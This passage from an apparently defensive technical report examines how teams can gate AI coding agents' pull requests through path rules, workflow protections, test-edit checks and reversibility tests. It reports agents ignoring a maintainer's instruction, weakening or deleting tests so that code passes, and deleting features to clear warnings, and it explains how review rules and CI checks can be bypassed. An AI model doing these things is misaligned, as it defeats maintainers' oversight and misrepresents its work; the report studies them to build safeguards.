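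Since size predicts effort so well, Dao and colleagues checked whether the model could do anything else. They divided changes into four groups by size and ranked each group separately. The last two columns show precision when reviewers read the top 20% of a group:

| Lines changed | AUC, all features | Precision, size alone | Precision, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 51 | 0.96 | 0.9% | 3.5% |
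| 51–124 | 0.88 | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| 124–324 | 0.82 | 32.9% | 50.4% |
| Over 324 | 0.88 | not given | not given |

The model has its highest AUC and its lowest precision on the smallest changes. This can happen because changes that need high review effort are extremely rare in that group. The top 20% of the group's 1,699 changes is 340 changes, and a precision of 3.5% means that about 12 of them needed high effort. Because the AUC is so high, there were probably few others lower in the ranking. If there were none, even a perfect ranking would have had a precision of 3.5%.

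The AUC measures how well the changes are ranked. A typical high-effort change ranked above 96% of the low-effort ones, with about 67 low-effort changes still ahead of it. A team could use this ranking to review far fewer than 20% of its small changes. Fewer than 1% of them are high-effort, so if 20% are flagged, nearly every flag is wrong.

The extra features were most useful for changes of 124 to 324 lines. Of the 336 changes flagged in that group, about 170 took a lot of effort to review, compared with about 111 when they were flagged by size alone. This helps because a team can't predict from length alone which of its fairly large changes will be hard to review.

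### Small changes that stalled

Dao and colleagues read through changes that needed a lot of review effort but that their model had missed. Among them were small changes that looked safe and didn't modify the build pipeline, but had stalled after a reviewer gave feedback that required judgement. The team doesn't report how many there were.

It does measure abandonment, or "ghosting", which it defines as a rejected change that received a human response but no new commit for more than 14 days afterward. About 90 of the 2,364 changes that received human feedback (3.8%) met this definition. Changes whose descriptions contained a plan were abandoned less often. The definition doesn't distinguish between cases where the agent gave up, the developer who launched it gave up, or a maintainer simply declined the idea. Li and colleagues add that some agents could not respond to review comments at all,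 in which case a stall is weak evidence of how difficult the change was.

A case in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) shows why long reviews are hard to predict. In an open-source project called instructor, the AI agent Devin edited a file that the maintainer wanted left alone. The maintainer wrote "Don't edit this file at all", but Devin's next revision still did not fully restore it, and the change merged only after several rounds of discussion. A later change by Devin, in the same repository and with the same reviewer, merged with very little discussion. Counting changed lines could not have shown that the maintainer wanted the file left alone. If the project had made the file a protected path, where any edit needs a named person's approval, a gate could have flagged the change before the discussion began.

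### A study that found effort hard to predict

In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) also used AIDev but reached a more cautious conclusion. They tried to predict whether each change by a person or an agent would merge, how many review comments it would draw and how long it would take to merge.

Pansuriya and colleagues report that acceptance is predictable, with an F1 of 0.958 for the best model. But 91.8% of the changes in their sample merged, so always predicting "merged" gives a precision of 0.918, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.957. Judged by AUC, acceptance was only modestly predictable too. The best AUC was 0.676, and it fell to 0.609 for the same type of model when the sample held equal numbers of human and agent changes. The original sample also probably leaves out many rejected changes, because Haque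 and colleagues found that only about 77% of the 31,284 closed agent changes in AIDev's smaller set had merged.

Pansuriya and colleagues report R² for their effort predictions, which is the share of the variation between changes that a model's predictions account for. An R² of 0 means the model predicts no better than guessing the average every time. They reached 0.20 for the number of comments and 0.12 for the time to merge, with average errors of one comment and 24 hours.

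The contrast with an AUC of 0.957 comes partly from the targets. Dao and colleagues needed only to place each change in the right group, whereas R² depends on how close each prediction is to the exact number of comments. If one change draws 12 comments and another draws 60, both are "high cost" in the first study. In the second study, a model that predicts 12 for each has a squared error of 48², or 2,304, on the longer discussion, as much as 2,304 predictions that are each off by one comment. A few very long discussions can therefore greatly lower the R² of a model that sorts most changes correctly.

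The difference in samples probably matters as much. Pansuriya and colleagues predicted comment counts only where they could reliably link discussion records to a change, which may have removed many of the changes without comments that were easy for the other model to predict. Their features also omit the agent's name, so their model could not use the fact that Codex's changes rarely attract comments. They assigned changes to the training and test groups at random, which lets the same repositories and weeks appear in both. This usually makes prediction easier, so the testing method can't explain their lower scores.

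The studies also use different baselines, which makes them harder to compare. One measures its gain over a ranking by size. The other compares its acceptance models with a constant answer and a simple rule, but gives no ranking by size for effort. Nobody has tested both targets on one sample, so this explanation of the disagreement is likely but unproven. Both studies found that the amount and spread of edits predict effort better than most other features do. Pansuriya and colleagues found that the length of the title and description mattered more for acceptance.

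Models that use only the code change probably shouldn't be built to predict time to merge. Russo found that 57.7% of merged agent changes merged within six minutes, while those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. For waits of several hours, the typical wait was about 2.8 times as long in a repository one standard deviation slower than average. Such delays depend on who is available and how the project works, which the diff doesn't show. A team can use a forecast based on structure to sort its queue, but not to predict when the work will be finished.

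### Effort, rejection and harm

A review is worthwhile when *p* × *L* × *c* > *R*, where *R* is the effort the review takes. A forecast of review effort estimates only *R*, so a high forecast, taken alone, is a reason not to read a change. Dao and colleagues recommend rejecting complex changes early if they come without a plan, which saves reviewers' time. Predicted effort would identify the changes that most need a person only if it also rose with the chance of a fault or the damage a fault could do.

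Whether a pull request was rejected is a poor proxy for the review effort it needs. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 353 rejected agent pull requests by hand in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*. They found a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests, in 35.7% of them. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and the remaining 33.1% showed no visible reason. A model trained to predict rejection would learn from all three groups, not only from the clear agent failures.

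A model trained to predict rejection might not learn much from simple features. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) tried to predict which security-related agent changes would be rejected, using features such as title length, description length and the type of security work. Its two models built on these features reached F1 scores of 0.47 and 0.45 for the rejected class. Flagging every change would have scored 0.55, since 38.3% of the test changes were rejected. A language model trained on the text of the titles and descriptions reached 0.64, so wording helped more in predicting rejection than it had in predicting effort.

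Acceptance also doesn't show that a change was sound. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes that agents had written for Python projects. It used SonarQube, a program that searches code for likely faults, to check each project before and after the fix. About 16% of the fixes introduced at least one new issue. Most issues concerned maintainability, but 48 were probable bugs, 41 of which SonarQube rated at its highest severity. The most common probable bug was a function call with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a program when that line runs. These are warnings from a tool, and nobody confirmed that they caused failures.

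High-stakes changes can also be closed quickly. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, security changes that adjusted settings, access rules or compliance files had a median time to closure of 0.86 hours, compared with 9.95 hours for new security features. A short review is no evidence that a mistake would do little harm, because an access rule that takes a minute to read may expose every customer's records if it is wrong.

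*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) comes closest of these studies to measuring harm. It followed merged changes for 90 days and looked for signs that developers had reverted them. The apparent revert rate for people's changes in the same repositories was 11.5%.

| Agent | Merged changes followed | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
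| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |

The agents whose changes got the most review were not the ones with the lowest revert rates. Copilot's changes drew the most human reviews, an average of 3.6 each, but its revert rate was statistically indistinguishable from the human one. Devin's changes typically received one or two quick reviews and had the highest revert rate. Codex wrote nearly all the changes that merged within a minute and had the lowest revert rate of all, which is evidence against treating a fast merge alone as a warning sign.

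Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to a change's most heavily edited file. This method misses faulty code that someone rewrote without saying so in the commit message, and it may count the reversal of a different change to the same file. People also choose which agent to give each task, so a low revert rate may reflect easier work.

Codex has a low revert rate but so many changes that it still accounts for roughly 1,080 reverts, about 60% of those recorded for the five agents. A gate that sends people mainly to the changes that will provoke the longest discussions will tend to pass over Codex's work, and so could miss many of these reverts.

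## Touched paths and pipeline files

The paths of the files a change touches give a better idea of how much damage it could do than a forecast of review effort does, because most projects keep tests, database scripts and deployment settings in predictable places. A path rule combines a file pattern with the people who must approve edits to matching files. In the login example, a rule for the folder .github/workflows would flag the edit to deploy.yml even though the edit is small.

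### How a path rule works

On GitHub, teams usually write these rules in a file called CODEOWNERS, with a pattern and one or more owners on each line. Here is an invented one:

```
*              @developers
/.github/      @release-team
/migrations/   @data-team
*.yml          @docs-team
```

When several patterns match a file, GitHub uses the last one, according to its *About code owners*. This causes a serious mistake in the invented file. Workflow files usually end in .yml, so the last line assigns them to the documentation team instead of the release team. Moving that line up to second place would fix it.

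Small mistakes in a CODEOWNERS file can also remove protection. GitHub skips any line with invalid syntax, and it assigns no owner if the named team doesn't exist or can't write to the repository. If a path has no owner, anyone with write access can approve a change to it. If a line names two owners, approval from either one is enough.

The file alone only triggers a request for review. Approval is compulsory only if an administrator requires it for a protected branch, usually the main version of the code. Even then, GitHub's *About protected branches* says that administrators are exempt by default, and that an approval still counts after new commits unless the team chooses to cancel it. An agent could therefore revise a workflow again after its owner had approved it. GitHub's *Review Copilot output* says that when someone asks Copilot, GitHub's own agent, for a change, that person's approval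 doesn't count towards the required number.

GitLab lets teams divide the CODEOWNERS file into sections. GitLab's *Syntax of CODEOWNERS file* explains that the last matching rule in each section applies, so a file that matches rules in two sections can need approval from both the database team and the security team. Teams can also exempt files, and GitLab's own example exempts those that "automation" updates, including .gitlab-ci.yml, which defines the project's pipeline. A team that copied the example would no longer require owner approval for one of its most sensitive files. GitLab's *Advanced CODEOWNERS configuration* explains that if none of a rule's owners still has access to the project, GitLab automatically treats the rule as approved.

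The CODEOWNERS file needs an owner too. GitHub applies the version already on the target branch, so an agent can't avoid review by deleting a rule in the same change that the rule covers. But once the deletion merges, the rule no longer applies to later changes. If CODEOWNERS has no owner, an agent could get the deletion approved by any colleague with write access and then edit the workflow without the release team's approval.

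GitHub also offers path rules that it stores in the repository's settings, where an ordinary change can't alter them. These became generally available in February 2026, according to GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026). Only administrators and people with a special permission can edit them, and a team can also block all commits to listed paths, as GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* explains. These settings suit protected paths better than a file that anyone can propose to change.

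### What a mistake in each kind of file can do

| Kind of file | Typical paths | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | src/ | Break a feature until someone restores the earlier code |
| Tests | tests/ | Let later faults pass unnoticed |
| Build scripts | Makefile, pom.xml | Turn sound code into a faulty program |
| CI/CD workflows | .github/workflows/, .gitlab-ci.yml | Switch off checks, leak credentials or release the wrong version |
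| Deployment and infrastructure definitions | Dockerfile, *.tf | Take servers offline or replace a live database |
| Database migrations (scripts that alter a live database) | migrations/, *.sql | Destroy stored data |
| Agent instructions | AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md | Change how agents carry out every later task |

This classification is based on what each kind of file controls, not on measured failure rates. It is also coarse, since application code includes both button colours and password checks. Teams can add narrower rules. GitHub's announcement gives the example of requiring two approvals from the security team for any edit to authentication files.

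Agent instructions are the easiest kind to misclassify. Most are Markdown files, the format projects also use for documentation, so a gate that exempts documentation may exempt them too. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) had four agents work on small programming projects with and without a 278-word rules file, then scored the results with tests the agents couldn't see. With the file, Codex CLI's pass rate fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

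The cause was a conflict between two sensible rules. One was to add idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request, and the other was to do exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI followed the first and added a requirement that the task didn't contain. The experiment was small, with Codex CLI run once on each of twelve projects. But Dhuri wrote the file and didn't foresee the conflict, so a reviewer might well have missed it too and approved the file.

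Some instruction files are also pipelines. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, developers describe a recurring task in Markdown, and a compiler turns the description into a workflow that runs an agent. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,248 of these files. In the project that hosts the .NET runtime, one agent investigates failures in the pipeline and a second tries to repair them. A third assesses their work every day and proposes edits to their instructions, and people review the edits before merging them.

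A rule for such projects should cover both the Markdown and the compiled workflow. Of 365 projects that used the system, 108 took the instructions for at least one workflow from another repository, where their own path rules don't apply.

Paths also don't show which ordinary-looking workflows start an agent. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes et al., 2026) found 6,345 repositories whose workflows had invoked or configured coding agents, often in files without distinctive names. The researchers had to search the files' contents for commands such as "claude -p", and a gate could run the same search.

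### Why a workflow file differs from ordinary code

A fault in application code usually has to get through tests, review and a staged release before it harms users. Workflow files control many of those safeguards, so an edit to one can do harm earlier and more widely:

1. **It runs automatically.** A workflow starts when a listed event occurs, such as a proposed change, a merge or a scheduled time. GitHub can therefore run an edited workflow as soon as someone proposes the edit, before anyone has read it. Some events are safer in this respect, because they start a workflow only if its file is already on the default branch, as GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* notes.
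2. **It may hold credentials.** Workflows often need passwords or access tokens to publish packages and update servers. They also use "actions", which are reusable steps that other people may have written. GitHub's *Secure use* warns that a single compromised action could reach every secret configured for the repository, and might be able to alter the code.
3. **It decides which checks a change faces.** If an edit removes the test step, the change that contains the edit runs without those tests. After it merges, so does every later change.

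Because of the third property, a change can weaken its own tests but can't remove its own reviewer. GitHub takes the approval rules from the target branch, but for an ordinary pull request it runs the workflow as edited by the change. *About protected branches* adds that a required check passes if its status is "skipped", so an edit could give the test job a condition that is never true and GitHub would still allow the merge.

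Another trigger, pull_request_target, uses the workflow from the default branch, so it ignores the edit. But it can expose secrets to code from outsiders, so it isn't a general remedy. RunsOn, a company that sells servers for running workflows, says the trigger has caused enough compromises for GitHub to tighten it several times.

By default, GitHub doesn't run any workflows on Copilot's changes until a person approves the run. GitHub's *Configuring agent settings* advises that person to be "especially alert" to edits in the workflows folder. Waiting for approval slows the agent down because it can't find out whether its tests pass until the workflows run. Administrators have been able to turn off the approval requirement since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

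### How agents' pipeline edits turn out

Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, counted these edits in the smaller AIDev set. About 1.1% of the file changes that agents made were to CI/CD files. Files in YAML, a common text format for settings, accounted for 3.25% of all changes, and 33.75% of those YAML changes concerned CI/CD. The abstract mistakenly gives 3.25% as the CI/CD share.

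The share of changes that contain a pipeline edit is much higher, at 7.1% (2,383 of 33,580). Flagging all of them would use more than a third of a 20% review budget.

| | With a CI/CD edit | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that merged | 67.77% | 71.80% |
| Workflow runs that succeeded | 75.59% | 74.87% |

The gap in merge rates partly reflects which agents edit pipelines. Codex has the highest merge rate, and Ghaleb's figures imply that it wrote between a third and a half of the changes with CI/CD edits, compared with 65% of all changes. Copilot's and Devin's changes merged more often when they included a CI/CD edit. Only Codex's merge rate clearly dropped, from 82.89% to 77.01%.

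The difference in build success is small enough to be due to chance. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are "as reliable as regular code" and suggests that most may not need extra scrutiny.

A second study of AIDev shows how much these success rates depend on the counting method. In *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows*, Shah, Habib and colleagues (2026) analysed 61,837 workflow runs, keeping only those that an agent had triggered and that ended in success or failure. They found that Codex had the highest success rate, at 94%, whereas Ghaleb found that it had the lowest, at 64%. Only 180 of Shah and colleagues' runs were from Codex, and Ghaleb's data also include cancelled runs. Ghaleb's comparison between changes with and without CI/CD edits is sounder than either ranking of agents because it counts both groups the same way.

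Shah and colleagues also classified the changes with failed workflows by their titles, and CI/CD work accounted for 3.42% of them. This share of the failures would suggest that CI/CD work is unusually risky only if such work made up less than 3.42% of all changes, and the study doesn't give that figure. Ghaleb's 7.1% isn't a substitute, because it includes changes whose main purpose was something else, such as a login fix that also edits a workflow.

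The same study found that workflows succeeded somewhat less often in repositories with more agent changes (a correlation of −0.34). The agents may not have caused the failures, since busy projects may also have more demanding pipelines.

### The case for flagging pipeline edits anyway

Neither study shows that pipeline edits fail visibly more often than other changes, so a rule that flags them has to be justified by their blast radius (how much of a system a faulty change can damage) rather than their error rate. In the rule *p* × *L* × *c* > *R*, a larger blast radius raises *L*, the loss from a bad change.

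Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a review costs $60 and catches half of all problems, and that 2% of pipeline edits are faulty, the same share as for ordinary changes. Reviewing pipeline edits saves money if the average fault costs more than $60 / (0.02 × 0.5), or $6,000. A fault in a workflow that labels bug reports would cost much less, but a leaked password for the live servers could cost far more.

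The error rates may not actually be equal, because a passing build is weak evidence when the change has altered the build. If a test fails and the agent removes the test step, the next run succeeds, and Ghaleb's method counts it as a success. The method can also miss damage because it covers about three workflow runs per change, so an edit that breaks one workflow may still leave two successful runs. On the other hand, people and agents often need several attempts to get a workflow right, which adds failed runs even when the final version is sound. The totals don't show which of these effects is largest.

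This objection weakens Ghaleb's conclusion but strengthens the case for a flag. A team can let many ordinary changes through because independent tests have checked them. When a change edits the pipeline that runs those tests, the team can no longer rely on them as an independent check, whatever the true error rate is.

Even when an agent's change leaves the pipeline files alone, passing tests give limited assurance, because tests can't find faults in lines they don't run. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 agent changes and found that existing tests ran only 27.0% of the changed lines in Python projects and 61.5% in Java projects.

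Another fair objection is that most workflow edits are harmless and a path rule can't distinguish them from harmful ones. A team could flag fewer edits by exempting workflows that hold no credentials and perform no required check. But the gate would have to examine the edited version of the workflow, because the edit might add a credential.

The flag prevents harm only if the reviewer catches the problem, which has probability *c*. Workflow files mix several languages, and Mozilla's *GitHub/Repository Security/GitHub Workflows & Actions* warns that they have "non-obvious variable expansion semantics", so text that looks harmless may turn into a command. Mozilla therefore recommends reviewers who have studied workflow security. Unlike a size limit, a path rule can send the change to such a reviewer as well as hold it back.

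### Edits to tests as a signal

A rule that flags every edit to a test would flag too much. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared 18,375 merged changes that involved an agent with 95,759 that showed no sign of one, all from 391 Java projects. About 60% of each group changed test code. Such edits are usually welcome, since new features need new tests. A gate therefore has to look for edits that make the tests easier to pass:

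| Edit | What the diff shows | Weakness of a simple search |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted test | A test file disappears, or a line such as "def test_timeout" appears only among the deletions | Also flags tests that someone moved or renamed |
| Skipped test | A new marker such as "skip" or "@Ignore" | Also flags tests that can't run on one operating system |
| Weakened test | Fewer or looser assertions (statements that make a test fail if a condition is false) | Misses an assertion that a weaker one replaces |
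| Narrower test run | New settings that leave out some of the tests | Also flags routine edits to the settings |

*TDFlow* (2025) describes a system of agents that write code to pass given tests. It lists all of these except outright deletion as ways to cheat. It also lists some that a path rule for tests can't detect because they leave the test files untouched, such as product code that behaves differently during a test.

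Weakened tests are the hardest to recognise by pattern. Milanese and colleagues look for tests that "lose their oracle", meaning they had at least one check before the change and have none after it. They call this the most direct syntactic form of weakening. If an agent instead replaces "assert total == 90" with "assert total > 0", the test still has one assertion, so neither this measure nor a count of assertions would flag it, even though the test now accepts any positive total.

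Available measurements suggest that agents don't delete tests especially often. Milanese and colleagues compared changes of the same size within the same project. The odds that a change deleted a test were 23% to 49% lower when an agent was involved, depending on the type of work, and the odds that it added one were 50% to 58% higher. Edits to existing tests also added assertions more often when an agent took part. However, the study covers only merged changes, so reviewers may already have rejected the worst deletions. People also contributed to many of the agents' changes.

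*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 changes in which agents tried to make software faster. It classed only three (1%) of the 472 changes that touched test files as removing tests. The changes still deleted 123 test files in total, though two very large changes account for 76 of them.

These figures don't measure how often agents cheat, because they don't show why a test disappeared. Milanese and colleagues cite older research in which developers usually deleted failing tests because the code they tested no longer existed. A gate could therefore avoid some false alarms by allowing a test deletion when the same change also deletes the code under test. It would still flag the login change, which removes test_timeout.py but keeps the session code. The test may be obsolete because the agent had to change how timeouts work, or the agent may have removed it because it failed. A reviewer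 who knows what the timeout should be can probably tell quickly which happened.

A test that uses a mock, a stand-in for a real component such as a payment service, may pass even if the real component would fail. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. Added mocks are too common to justify a flag on their own, and many will be appropriate.

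GitHub is testing a rule that blocks a change if test coverage, the share of code that the tests run, falls by more than a set amount. This should catch many deleted or skipped tests without searching for particular words. It wouldn't catch the weaker assertion about the total, because the test still runs the same code.

A harmful omission does not appear in the diff. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode could repair failing tests, but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour. An agent that responds only to failures will leave such a test unchanged, so no signal based on edited test files can flag it.

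## Deletions and changes that cannot be undone

A deleted test is easy to get back, because version control keeps earlier versions of every file that a team has committed. The same goes for deleted code in general: a team can revert the change and the text returns. Deleted state is different. It covers everything a change can destroy that version control doesn't hold or can no longer reach:

| What disappears | Why reverting the code doesn't help | What might |
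|---|---|---|
| Database rows and columns | The repository holds the scripts that shape the database, not its contents | A backup |
| Storage volumes (virtual disks) | Git doesn't store what is on the disk | A snapshot, if it outlives the volume |
| Untracked files, such as local settings | Nobody ever committed them | A copy elsewhere |
| Rewritten history | A forced push can drop commits from the shared branch | A colleague's copy of the repository |
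| Backups | They may be the last copy | A second backup under separate control |
| Messages already sent | People have read them | Nothing, though a correction may limit the harm |

*Task-State Governance* (2026) calls an action "compensatable" if a second action can offset it. For example, a cancellation can offset a mistaken notification, even though people have already received it.

Deleting code can also cause data loss if the code isn't restored in time. If an agent removes the function that records refunds and the team restores it two days later, the function works again, but the refunds from those two days have no record. Similarly, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that restoring a local file doesn't withdraw a release that has already gone out.

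### A test of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever made the change must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. A team also needs to know how long a restore takes and whether the backup is safe, which gives five questions to ask about a change:

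1. Does it act on anything outside the repository, or on files that Git has never stored? If not, reverting it is enough and the other questions don't arise.
2. Has anyone tested a way to restore what it could destroy? An untested backup may be incomplete or unreadable.
3. How long would a restore take? Copying back a two-terabyte database at 200 megabytes a second takes almost three hours, before anyone has checked the result.
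4. What would be lost meanwhile? This includes data written after the last backup, and any later work that the restore would overwrite.
5. Can the credentials that make the change also destroy the backup? Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its test and still depend on credentials whose theft would destroy the recovery path too.

A program can answer only the first question from the change itself. The team has to answer the others in advance, for each database, disk or outside service, and keep the answers where the gate can read them. If any answer is bad or missing, the change should wait for a person to review it.

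Restoring a saved copy of a file to undo one change can also erase later changes. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, then had another writer edit a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy undid the first edit but erased the second in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares both edited versions with the original, removed only the first edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

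They found the same problem in databases and in Git. After the program created a table and someone else added a row to it, deleting the table restored the database to its exact original state but destroyed the row. After a colleague committed work on top of the agent's, the usual command for undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. These were small tests on prepared files, so they show that an undo can fail in these ways but not how often it does. They are still a good reason to check that a restore preserves later work as well as bringing back the old data.

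### A two-line migration beside a 900-line clean-up

In this invented example, an agent proposes two changes to an online shop on the same afternoon. One deletes 900 lines of code for a discontinued loyalty scheme. The other adds a database migration:

```
ALTER TABLE customers
  DROP COLUMN delivery_notes;
```

| | Loyalty code | Delivery notes |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | 0 | 2 |
| Lines deleted | 900 | 0 |
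| Acts outside the repository | No | Yes |
| After the team reverts the change | All 900 lines return | The column is still missing |

Ranking the two changes by size puts them in the wrong order, because the one that needs review less is 450 times larger than the migration. Counting only deleted lines is even worse, because Git records the migration's instruction to destroy the data as two added lines and no deleted ones.

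Reverting the second change removes the script from the repository but doesn't affect the database. Many migrations include a reverse step, but running it doesn't restore the data either. GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations* gives a sample migration that removes the `updated_at` column from the users table. Its reverse step adds a column with the same name and type, but the new column is empty.

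Suppose 60,000 customers had delivery notes, the last backup ran at 2 a.m. and the migration deleted them at 3 p.m. Restoring the whole database from the backup would recover most of the notes but erase 13 hours of orders. It would be safer to load the backup into a separate database and copy only the notes across, matching them by customer number. Customers would still lose any notes they wrote after 2 a.m., and couriers would have no notes until the copying finished.

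The loyalty code passes the test at the first question if it really is unused. If another program still calls it, that program breaks until someone reverts the change, as with any ordinary bug.

### Migrations

A path rule for the migrations folder would flag the delivery-notes change, but it would also flag every migration that only adds something. A gate can be more selective if it searches the script for destructive commands. In SQL, these include "DROP TABLE", "DROP COLUMN", "TRUNCATE" (which empties a table) and "DELETE FROM". Web frameworks have their own, such as remove_column in Ruby on Rails.

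The search should cover only the forward step of a migration. When a migration adds a column, its reverse step contains remove_column, so searching the whole file would flag some of a team's safest migrations. The search will also miss some destructive statements, such as "UPDATE customers SET delivery_notes = ''", which erases the same notes as the example but contains none of the listed words.

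When a migration removes a column, *Strong Migrations*, an add-on for Rails, stops it and prints "Dangerous operation detected". The warning is about crashes, not lost data. Rails caches the list of a table's columns, so a running program can fail when one is removed. The developer must first release code that ignores the column, then wrap the removal in a `safety_assured` block. An agent can write that block as easily as a person can, and the block doesn't show whether anyone needs the data. If a team uses the add-on, its gate should therefore also flag `safety_assured`.

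Alternatively, the gate can run the migration on an empty copy of the database and compare the structure before and after. This finds a missing column regardless of how the script is worded, though it can't detect deleted rows. It also raises false alarms when someone renames a column. The comparison tool mysqldiff treats a rename as a deletion followed by an addition, according to *Replicability and Reproducibility of a Schema Evolution Study in Embedded Databases* (2020). The gate could ask for a quick confirmation when a column disappears and another of the same type appears in the same table. It shouldn't pass such changes automatically, because the two columns may be unrelated.

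### Infrastructure previews

Some infrastructure tools calculate what they will destroy before they do it. Terraform, made by HashiCorp, reads files that describe the servers, disks and databases a team wants, compares them with what exists, and prints a plan. The plan ends with a line such as "Plan: 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy". *Terraform plan*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, shows that programs can read each of these counts separately.

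The counts aren't enough for a gate, because they don't show which resource Terraform will destroy. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* describes a fuller version of the plan, which lists the actions for each resource. A replacement appears as "delete" and "create", in either order. HashiCorp therefore suggests that programs scan the actions for "delete", which catches plain deletions and both kinds of replacement.

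A tiny edit can cause a deletion. If someone lowers the number of copies of a server from 3 to 2, Terraform plans to delete one. If someone edits a property that can't be altered on an existing database, Terraform plans to replace the database, and the new one starts empty. The plan shows which property forced the replacement, so a reviewer can find the cause quickly. Renaming a resource in the files can also make Terraform plan a replacement unless the author records the move. That deletion is real, unlike the one mysqldiff reports for a renamed column.

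Several details can make such a gate fail:

- It should search only the list of resource changes. The plan also marks a removed output value with "delete", and an output value is just a result that Terraform reports.
- Terraform's live messages use a different vocabulary. HashiCorp's *Machine-Readable UI* lists "replace" as an action of its own, so a search of those messages for "delete" alone misses every replacement.
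- The team should save the plan that the gate checked and apply that file. A fresh plan may contain different actions if something has changed in between.
- An "update" can destroy data too. If someone shortens the time that a database keeps its backups, the older backups may disappear although the database itself stays.

### Commands

To catch deletions that an agent makes from the command line, a gate has to check each command before it runs. Obvious patterns to flag include recursive deletion ("rm -r"), "git clean", which removes untracked files, and "git push --force", which overwrites shared history. GitHub offers a better defence against forced pushes because it can refuse them on protected branches, however the agent words the command.

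Any list of dangerous commands will be incomplete. Waghmare and Sufi instead recommend that the gate recognise narrowly defined safe commands and treat everything else as irreversible. They warn that even a database query beginning with SELECT, which normally only reads data, can call a function that does more than read.

The approval gate causes many interruptions. Applied to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent tasks, it would have requested approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per task. Of the 770 tasks the agent had originally completed, only 119 would have run without a request. The tasks came from general tests of agents, not programming, so a coding team's figures could be quite different.

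It is also hard to decide what counts as reversible. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can call, from "no effect" to "irreversible". Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. The review's ratings matched the originals for only 75 tools and were more severe for 67. Some of the disagreements were about whether outsiders might see a change and who could repair it. A team that asks the same questions about its own systems can expect some disagreement too.

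### What deletion predicts

The main reason to flag changes that destroy state is *L*, the size of the loss. The evidence that deletion also raises *p*, the chance that a change is bad, is much weaker.

Most defect research can't show how often deletions cause bugs because SZZ, the usual labelling method, never identifies a change that only deletes lines as the source of a bug. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) instead used records from the Linux kernel, whose developers name the faulty earlier change when they fix a bug. They named a faulty change 79,649 times, and in 585 of those cases (0.73%) the change added no lines. Such changes make up 5.30% of all changes to Linux, so they were named about one seventh as often as their share would suggest. The two percentages cover different periods, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

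Changes that only delete lines sometimes cause bugs. One faulty Linux change only removed a single call from the code for Nvidia's HDMI audio. In a second dataset, which draws a few bugs from each of many projects, Lyu and colleagues found that 9.46% of the faulty changes only deleted lines. They don't give the share among all changes in those projects, but in an earlier study of Apache projects that share never exceeded 4.6%, so deletions may have been riskier than average in the second dataset. The Linux result deserves more weight because the second dataset is far smaller and contains only bugs whose fixes identified the change that caused them, though Linux has unusually strict review.

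When a change both adds and deletes lines, the effects of the two counts are hard to separate. *Investigation of Dataset Features for Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2021) notes that the counts are highly correlated, and that some earlier work excluded both from its models and used them only to estimate inspection effort. Bludau and Pretschner found that the number of added syntax-tree elements was among the three best predictors of a defect in five of their six projects. A team has little reason to give deleted lines extra weight in a model of ordinary bugs.

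Research on database changes deals more with broken code than with lost data. *An Empirical Study on the Characteristics of Database Access Bugs* (2024) traces some bugs in Java programs to changes in a database's structure, and cites earlier work in which such changes required substantial edits to the code. The study examines bugs, not all migrations, so it can't show what share of migrations go wrong.

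### Files that an agent deletes to clear a warning

Checking for deletions is a good way to catch an agent that has removed a feature instead of fixing it. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026), three Claude models tried to repair pull requests with planted violations of project rules, such as a data module that imports a web page's code. An agent can clear such a violation by fixing the file or by deleting it, but deleting it also removes the feature that the pull request was supposed to add. The largest model, working alone, removed the feature in 44 of 125 runs.

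If an agent deletes a file that was added earlier in the same pull request, a comparison with the main branch won't show the deletion, because neither the main branch nor the final version contains the file. To detect it, a review gate has to compare the final version with the pull request's earlier commits.

Wynter also tested a checker that tells the agent which rules it has broken and warns it when a new file has disappeared. These are the runs, out of 125 for each model, in which the feature vanished:

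| Model | With the deletion warning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 19 |
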